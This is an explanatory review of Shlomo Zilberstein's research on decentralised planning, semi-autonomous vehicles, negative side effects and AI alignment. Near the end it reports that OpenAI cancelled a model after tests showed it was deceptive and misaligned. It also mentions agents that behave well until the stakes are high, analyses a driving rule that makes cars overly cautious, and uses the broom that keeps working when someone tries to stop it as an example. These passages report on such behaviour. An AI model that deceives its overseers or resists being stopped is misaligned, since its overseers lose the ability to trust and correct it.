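In *Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs* (2007), Seuken and Zilberstein gave up the guarantee of finding the best policy. They had noticed that most of the policies an exact planner stores are useful only in situations that will never arise. Their planner still builds policies from the last step backwards, but it also uses rules of thumb to estimate which situations the team is likely to be in at each step. One such rule is to assume that the agents can see the state. The planner keeps only a fixed number of policies, the ones that do best in the likely situations. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

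This made it possible to plan much further ahead. Earlier methods couldn't get past 10 steps on the standard test problems, while the new one planned 100,000 steps of the radio problem within a day. Over four steps it achieved the optimal score of 3.89. Over eight it scored 7.49, against 7.40 for the best competing method, and over 100 it scored 90.29, against 48.39 for random behaviour.

The radio problem is fairly easy, though. In the 2004 version, the first node has a new message ready nine times in ten and the second one time in ten. If the first node always sends and the second never does, the team earns 1 point in the first step and an average of 0.9 in each later step, for a total of 90.1 over 100 steps. Planning raises that total by about 0.2 points.

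Seuken and Zilberstein also thought the existing tests were too simple. Later in 2007, in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, they introduced a harder one in which two robots push boxes around a grid. Either robot can push a small box to the goal for 10 points, but the large box is worth 100 and moves only when both push it at the same time. The robots can't communicate, and each sees only what is directly in front of it.

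Their first method could not handle this problem because each robot can make five different observations. Even with only two actions and five stored policies per robot, it would have to compare more than 39 million pairs of policies at every step. The improved method plans in detail only for the most likely observations and uses a quick local search for the rest. A robot that has just turned away from a door, for example, is unlikely to see that door next. Over 10 steps the robots scored 189, against −8 for random behaviour, and over 100 steps they scored 2,112, against −121. The robots had to cooperate to get these scores, but nobody knew the optimum, so the results don't show how far below it the method fell.

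Seuken and Zilberstein proved a limit on the loss from ignoring unlikely observations, namely

T² × (1 − ε) × (R_max − R_min),

where ε is the smallest total probability, in any situation, of the observations that the planner takes into account, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. This is weaker than it looks. The most that any policy can lose over T steps is T × (R_max − R_min), so for a 10-step task the formula says something new only if the ignored observations have a total probability below 10%. It also leaves out the loss from deleting policies, which they couldn't bound. They described the bound's significance as mainly theoretical.

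In the same year, Amato, Alan Carlin and Zilberstein developed a method that limits the loss of quality instead of the memory, according to *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*. Neither approach fully avoids the difficulty established by the theorem, because Zinovi Rabinovich and others had proved in 2003 that even getting within a fixed distance of the optimum is NEXP-hard.

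### Teams that interact less

Another way to make planning easier is to consider only teams whose members affect each other less. Becker, Zilberstein, Lesser and Claudia Goldman studied agents that share a reward but otherwise don't interact. For example, two Mars rovers at separate sites can't move each other or affect what the other sees, but photographs of the same rock from both sides may be worth more than two unrelated pictures. Such agents are transition-independent and observation-independent. The researchers were the first to describe this type of DEC-MDP and solve it optimally, according to *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012).

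Their coverage-set algorithm finds a set of policies for one rover that includes a best response to any policy the other might follow. It then searches only that set for the best pair of policies. Petrik and Zilberstein later rewrote the problem as a bilinear program, a standard form in mathematical optimisation, so that they could apply existing techniques to it.

Goldman and Zilberstein proved in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) that this case is NP-complete. It is still hard, but far easier than the general problem, because a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. This is possible because a rover learns nothing useful about its partner from past observations, so its policy needs to depend only on its present state and the time. For a rover with 10 possible states and 10 steps to plan, such a policy has 100 entries, while one that depended on everything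 the rover had seen could have more than a billion.

Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, found that this class of easier problems is small. If the agents have separate rewards but can affect each other's states, the problem is NEXP-complete again, even when an agent's only effect on another is to change which actions are available to it. Their example is two people who ignore each other, except that whoever takes the only rowboat across a stream leaves the other without one. Planning for teams in which one agent's actions can enable another's is just as hard in general, but the complexity drops to NP if the number of such links grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states.

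Zilberstein's lab still uses the independence assumption. A 2024 model of side effects among several agents, listed by UMass Amherst, treats the agents' assigned tasks as independent.

### Does worst-case hardness matter?

The problems people actually want to solve may be easier than the worst case. Allen and Zilberstein stressed that high worst-case complexity doesn't mean the average case is hard, and pointed out that specialised methods had solved interesting examples of both the rowboat and the enabling type in reasonable time. However, average-case difficulty is hard to measure because it is often unclear what an "average" planning problem would be.

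The theorem is most useful as a guide to research. It makes it very unlikely that every team problem can be converted into a modest-sized POMDP and solved with existing software, as someone might reasonably have hoped before 2000. Zilberstein told Manning CICS, the UMass computing college, that the work taught researchers "not to expect perfect coordination in general" and to look for good approximations. Researchers still look for them. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024), Koops, Junges and Jansen sacrifice optimality to plan further ahead, partly by letting agents forget older observations. They built on the same kind of forward search as MAA\*.

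### Did this work establish the field?

When ACM SIGAI honoured Zilberstein in 2025, the selection committee wrote that his work "established the field" of decentralised MDPs, though the underlying problem is much older. Economists such as Jacob Marschak had studied teams with a common goal and different information since the 1950s. In 1982 Kai Hsu and Steven Marcus published a planning algorithm for agents that learn each other's information one step late. That year Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that even a simple decision problem with two separate decision makers is NP-complete, and they later noted that decentralised control of MDPs must be at least as hard.

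Leonid Peshkin and colleagues also published essentially the same model in 2000, under another name and with algorithms for approximate solutions. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman acknowledged this in their own paper and cited earlier versions from control theory. UMass Amherst therefore goes too far in calling their model the first rigorous mathematical framework for such decisions.

Zilberstein and his colleagues worked out the exact complexity of the problem and clearly explained how the model relates to MDPs and POMDPs, which AI researchers already used. When IFAAMAS gave the 2000 and 2002 papers its Influential Paper Award in 2019, the committee credited them with launching a subfield and cited the theses, prize-winning papers and book that followed. There is strong evidence that the papers established the field within AI planning, although Zilberstein and his colleagues did not discover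 the problem.

### From planning to learning

The planners described above require every probability in the model. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents instead learn their policies by trial and error, often with neural networks. When the agents share a goal, researchers often define the task as a DEC-POMDP. During training, the learning program can often use the full state of a simulator and every agent's observations, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. In the 2000 paper, too, planning was central and the agents acted separately.

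Deep-learning researchers have mostly adopted the problem definition rather than algorithms such as memory-bounded dynamic programming, which rely on known probabilities. Planning research has also continued, and now covers opponents as well as partners. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) deals with games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each sees only part of the situation. It cites Becker's work with Zilberstein, as well as later research that treats a DEC-POMDP as one very large MDP, whose "state" is the planner's probability for every combination of true state and past observations. The usual MDP equation then applies again, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps.

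## Autonomous vehicles, side effects and views on alignment

Many machines can't finish their work without a person's help. A robot vacuum cleaner can't climb stairs, and a self-driving car may fail to tell a plastic bag blowing across the road from a policeman signalling it to stop. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) called a machine semi-autonomous if it can work alone under some conditions but may need human help to reach its goal. Expectations for self-driving cars were high at the time. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had predicted in 2012 that they would be available to everyone within five years, and Nissan expected to sell them by 2020. Neither prediction came true, and the problem of sharing control with a driver remained.

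### Handing over control

Zilberstein's main requirement is that the machine can still reach its goal when the person takes over. He calls a state live if the machine can still reach the goal, with human help if necessary, and a dead end if it can't. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it stays in a live state by keeping its battery charged and waiting for instructions from Earth. A rover that can no longer recharge its flat battery has reached a dead end.

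A strong semi-autonomous system includes human help in its plans and always stays in a live state until that help comes. The Curiosity rover doesn't meet this definition because its plans contain only its own actions. Its engineers may be able to show that it will stay in a live state, but the rover can't work this out itself.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the machine models the person. It assumes that the person responds eventually, and the machine has to allow for delays and mistakes, for example by waiting or by overriding an action that leads to a dead end. Zilberstein cites a finding that drivers who don't look across a curve about 5 to 8 seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough. At 100 km/h a car covers about 220 metres in 8 seconds, so it must ask the driver to take over well before it is that close to the curve. The definition also has a gap, because a car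 that stops in the fast lane is in a live state as long as its driver can still finish the trip, unless the car's model includes the risk that another car will hit it.

Zilberstein proposed that the planner should put staying in a live state first, and only then look for the most efficient way to the goal. This kind of strict ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are equal. A plan that covers every possible state is usually too large to complete before setting off, but he suspected that a fairly small partial plan could often cover everything needed for safety, even if it did not yet reach the destination.

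### A small model for each road user

A self-driving car can't know in advance how many other cars and pedestrians it will meet at a junction. A POMDP suits each encounter, since the car can't see what the other driver or pedestrian intends, but a single POMDP for all of them quickly becomes too big. If each road user can be in 20 states, a joint model of ten road users has about 10 trillion states, while ten separate models have only 200 in total.

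*Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, 2017) took the second approach with a system called MODIA. Its designers prepare a model for each type of encounter, such as a car approaching from the left or a pedestrian at a crossing. During the drive, MODIA starts a copy of the right model for each road user it meets. Each copy recommends an action, and a rule called LEAF selects the recommendation that ranks highest in a preset order. If the order is "stop", "edge forward", "go", the car stops whenever at least one copy recommends stopping.

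This is safe to the extent that each model is right, but it can make the car too cautious. If each of ten copies independently recommends stopping one time in ten, the car can move only 35% of the time. Separate models also can't easily represent how road users affect each other, for instance when a pedestrian makes another driver brake.

Kyle Wray and colleagues tested MODIA in six scenarios in an industry-standard vehicle simulator and used it on a prototype car. Wray worked at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley while he was also at UMass, and Stefan Witwicki worked at the centre too. Zilberstein chaired the committee for Wray's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, and Witwicki was a member. According to UMass Amherst, Nissan has since used MODIA in experimental vehicles in the United States and Japan. By 2025 the work had led to more than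 20 patent applications, a dozen of them successful.

### Why models leave things out

A car may handle every junction correctly and still soak pedestrians by driving fast through a puddle. If its model covers travel time, traffic rules and collisions but not splashing, driving fast is the best policy. Zilberstein and his student Sandhya Saisubramanian, with Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, called this a negative side effect, meaning an undesirable effect of an agent's actions that its model leaves out.

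*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives real examples of such effects. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and got caught in it.

More careful design would prevent some of these accidents, but nobody can list every consequence of every action in advance. Designers also test a machine in one setting and sell it in others. For example, the problem with hair became known only when people in Asia began using the robots. And people disagree about what counts as harm, so a designer can't decide this for all users.

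Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish side effects from the value alignment problem, in which an agent's objective conflicts with human values. Their example is self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls and couldn't get going again. The users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars' programming didn't include edging forward to startle the birds. The developers later added this.

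### Learning what to avoid

A manufacturer could redesign the car's reward function to account for splashing, but it might then have to withdraw the car and repeat all the safety tests. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed leaving the tested model unchanged and adding a second reward function that contains only penalties for side effects. A longer version, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, appeared in 2022.

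The agent collects feedback on some of its actions, trains a program to predict the penalty for the rest, and then plans again with both reward functions. The feedback can take several forms:

- A person states the exact penalty for actions that the agent picks at random. This is the most informative kind, but few people could put a number on the harm done by a splash.
- A person approves or rejects such actions. A strict judge rejects everything harmful, so the agent can't tell a small harm from a large one. A lenient judge rejects only severe harm, so the agent never learns about the rest.
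- A person watches the agent work, stops it when it does something unacceptable and names a better action. This needs constant supervision.
- A person demonstrates the whole task, and the agent treats every difference from its own policy as a mistake.
- The agent tries actions itself and observes the penalties, preferably in a simulator if mistakes would be dangerous.

### Slack

The agent now has two goals, and they may conflict. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a park by three routes. The quickest goes over a flower bed.

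| Route | Time | Damage | Best choice if the slack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the flower bed | 10 minutes | 5 | under 1.5 minutes |
| Along the edge of the lawn | 11.5 minutes | 1 | from 1.5 to just under 4 minutes |
| On the path | 14 minutes | 0 | 4 minutes or more |

The robot's assigned task is to deliver quickly, and this comes first. Slack is the largest loss on that task that the robot may accept in order to reduce damage. With a slack of 2 minutes it may take up to 12 minutes, so it chooses the second route. With a slack of 4 minutes it chooses the third. In general, the agent looks for the policy π that

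minimises N(π), subject to V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ δ,

where N(π) is the expected penalty for side effects, V^π(s₀) is the expected reward for the task from the starting state s₀, V\*(s₀) is the highest possible value of that reward, and δ is the slack.

A more common approach is to add the two goals together, using a weight that converts damage into minutes. With any weight between 0.375 and 2.5, the robot would take the second route here. But this requires a common unit for delays and trampled flowers, and it's hard to predict how late a given weight will make the robot. With slack, the owner can instead choose a number of minutes and know that the expected delay won't exceed it.

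Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The planner solves the task once as usual and once with every harmful action removed, then takes the difference in time. In the park this is 14 − 10 = 4 minutes. If the robot can't finish the task without harmful actions, no amount of slack can avoid all side effects, and the user has to choose how much to allow.

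They acknowledge a weakness in the strict ranking. The agent uses as much slack as it needs, however small the benefit. A robot with 4 minutes of slack takes a route 2.5 minutes longer than the second one to prevent a single unit of damage, which the owner might not consider worthwhile.

The standard solution method is also stricter than the total slack, δ, requires. It compares actions one step at a time and keeps only those that lose at most (1 − γ) × δ, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The experiments use γ = 0.95, which allows a loss of up to 5% of the slack per step. The sum of these losses never exceeds the slack, so the guarantee holds. But the method may reject a good detour that adds most of its extra time at a single turn, even if the whole detour is within the slack.

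### A test with puddles

In one experiment, a simulated car crossed a grid of 15 × 15 squares. Each move carried a penalty of 1 at high speed or 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashed water, which carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. Slowing down at a puddle therefore added 1 to the penalty for the move but avoided the penalty for splashing. The researchers used five maps and averaged the results over 100 trials. They also ran a similar test with a robot pushing a box over different surfaces.

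When the car could avoid splashing, exact penalties for 500 randomly chosen actions considerably reduced the harm, as did 500 strict approvals or rejections. Corrections also reduced it with less feedback, since each one gave the car an acceptable action. Lenient approval did worse because it ignored mild splashes. More demonstrations didn't always help, since they provided no information about places the demonstrator never visited.

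The results show that the method can work, but the learning problem was very easy. The program predicted the penalty from only the car's speed, whether there was a puddle and whether there was a pedestrian. Each feature had two values, which made eight combinations, and the researchers had already chosen features that determine the harm. A real street has far more features, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter.

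### Changing the room instead of the robot

The most serious objection to learning from feedback is that the robot's model may lack the features it needs. If the model has no feature for rugs, the robot can't learn to keep off them, since a square with a rug looks the same to it as one without. Feedback also takes a lot of effort to collect, and no amount of it helps if the rug covers the whole floor.

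Two of the researchers, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), answered the objection in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* by giving people a different task. They suggest that the owner put a protective sheet over the rug, so the robot can keep its old policy without knowing anything about rugs.

In their method, the robot first plans its task and shows the owner some sample trips. The owner estimates the damage and, if it is too high, picks the change that prevents the most damage after subtracting the cost of making it. The robot plans again on an updated map. If it can no longer finish the task within its slack, they undo the change and try another. The damage never ends up higher than at the start, but it may stay above what the owner will tolerate if no available change is good enough or worth the cost.

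They tested this on a simulated box-pushing robot with 24 possible changes, such as moving a vase or covering a rug. After at most five sample trips, the method found a change that prevented the damage without affecting the robot's policy. Feedback on 500 actions did almost nothing unless the robot generalised from it, because a robot barred from one harmful action often switches to another that is just as bad.

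Changing the environment is most useful when many machines share it. In their driving example, filling a pothole has a cost of 2, and a car that drives fast through a shallow one incurs a penalty of 2. The repair only breaks even for one car, but it saves 18 for ten cars. The researchers simulated up to 300 cars and found substantial reductions in side effects. Feedback would have required someone to supervise each car.

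Saisubramanian and Zilberstein asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot or install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car, and analysed 180 valid responses for each scenario. About 74% said they would lay the sheet, and 92.5% said they would install the sensor. Of those willing to lay the sheet, 64% would pay $10 for it, which is just under half of all respondents in that scenario. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what people would do at home. Most people also can't rearrange a public street.

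In 2024 Zilberstein, Saisubramanian and two other colleagues extended the feedback method to teams whose members do separate tasks but can cause harm together, and coordinated agents did better than uncoordinated ones in two test domains, according to UMass Amherst's *Research*.

### Which goal comes first?

Saisubramanian and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it puts the task first. Zilberstein's 2015 paper puts safety first for dangers such as running out of battery on Mars.

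In their AAAI 2021 paper, Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Zilberstein also give ethical rules precedence over the task. The agent looks for the best policy among those that comply with an ethical theory. The developer can choose divine command theory, prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them) or virtue ethics. The researchers tried the approach in driving simulations and with planning and robotics experts.

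### Agents that judge other agents

Zilberstein's earlier work on teams assumed that every agent shares one goal and follows its part of a joint plan. His current project with Eugene Bagdasarian, a UMass colleague who works on security and privacy, deals with agents that work for different people and may not share a goal or follow a joint plan. According to Schmidt Sciences, which funds the project, they plan to develop a method for AI agents to evaluate how trustworthy other agents are and adjust their own behaviour.

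Today's agents are poorly equipped for this. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) points out that most of them keep no lasting memory of how others have behaved. Even a simple memory would help. Suppose an agent thinks another agent is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that a reliable agent is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer lowers the probability that the other agent is reliable from 50% to 11%. An agent without a memory would start again at 50% in the next conversation. Real cases are harder, because an agent may be honest about some things and not others, or behave well until the stakes are high.

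### "A fantasy"

On 25 October 2026, Zilberstein gave an interview at a conference at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Avi Blizovsky published it in Hebrew a month later on the science site Hayadan, as *Prof. Shlomo Zilberstein* (2026). The headline quotes Zilberstein as saying that fully aligned AI is "a fantasy". He argued that people can't rely on AI systems' goals to match their own exactly, and should plan for what happens when they don't.

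"Faithful obedience to instructions will not necessarily give you what you want," Zilberstein said. He illustrated this with Disney's film *Fantasia*, in which a sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water. The broom continues until the house is flooded, and when someone tries to break it, it splits into smaller brooms that keep working.

The broom fits the side-effects papers well, because its model includes the water it must carry but leaves out the floor. The papers also assume that designers will miss things, and offer ways to deal with the harm once the machine is in use. In the interview, though, Zilberstein uses "alignment" more broadly than in 2020, when he and his colleagues held that side effects don't necessarily indicate an alignment problem. He now gives the flooded house as an example of an alignment problem. His conclusion also goes further than the experiments, which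 dealt with dirty rugs and splashed pedestrians and left out catastrophic failures.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about alignment. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that AIs with motivations quite alien to ours can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He wants to control AIs' motivations and options well enough that people can use the AIs' work to make the next generation safer. He wrote the essay before he joined the AI company Anthropic, as he notes in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025).

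Carlsmith and Zilberstein disagree less than the headline suggests. Carlsmith doesn't need an AI to be fully aligned, and limiting its options is a way of planning for failure. The broom wouldn't meet his standard either, because it follows its instructions unsafely. The two differ more in emphasis. Carlsmith thinks developers can make AIs' motivations safe enough to rely on for important work, while Zilberstein stresses what to do when AIs' goals differ from people's.

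The side-effects experiments don't settle this. Their robots had no information about rugs or puddles until someone supplied it, whereas a modern language model can usually predict that people dislike dirty rugs. But an AI that can predict what people want may still not do it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of a model after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quoted Stuart Russell, Zilberstein's doctoral adviser, as saying "I think it's about time" in response. Russell shares Zilberstein's doubts.
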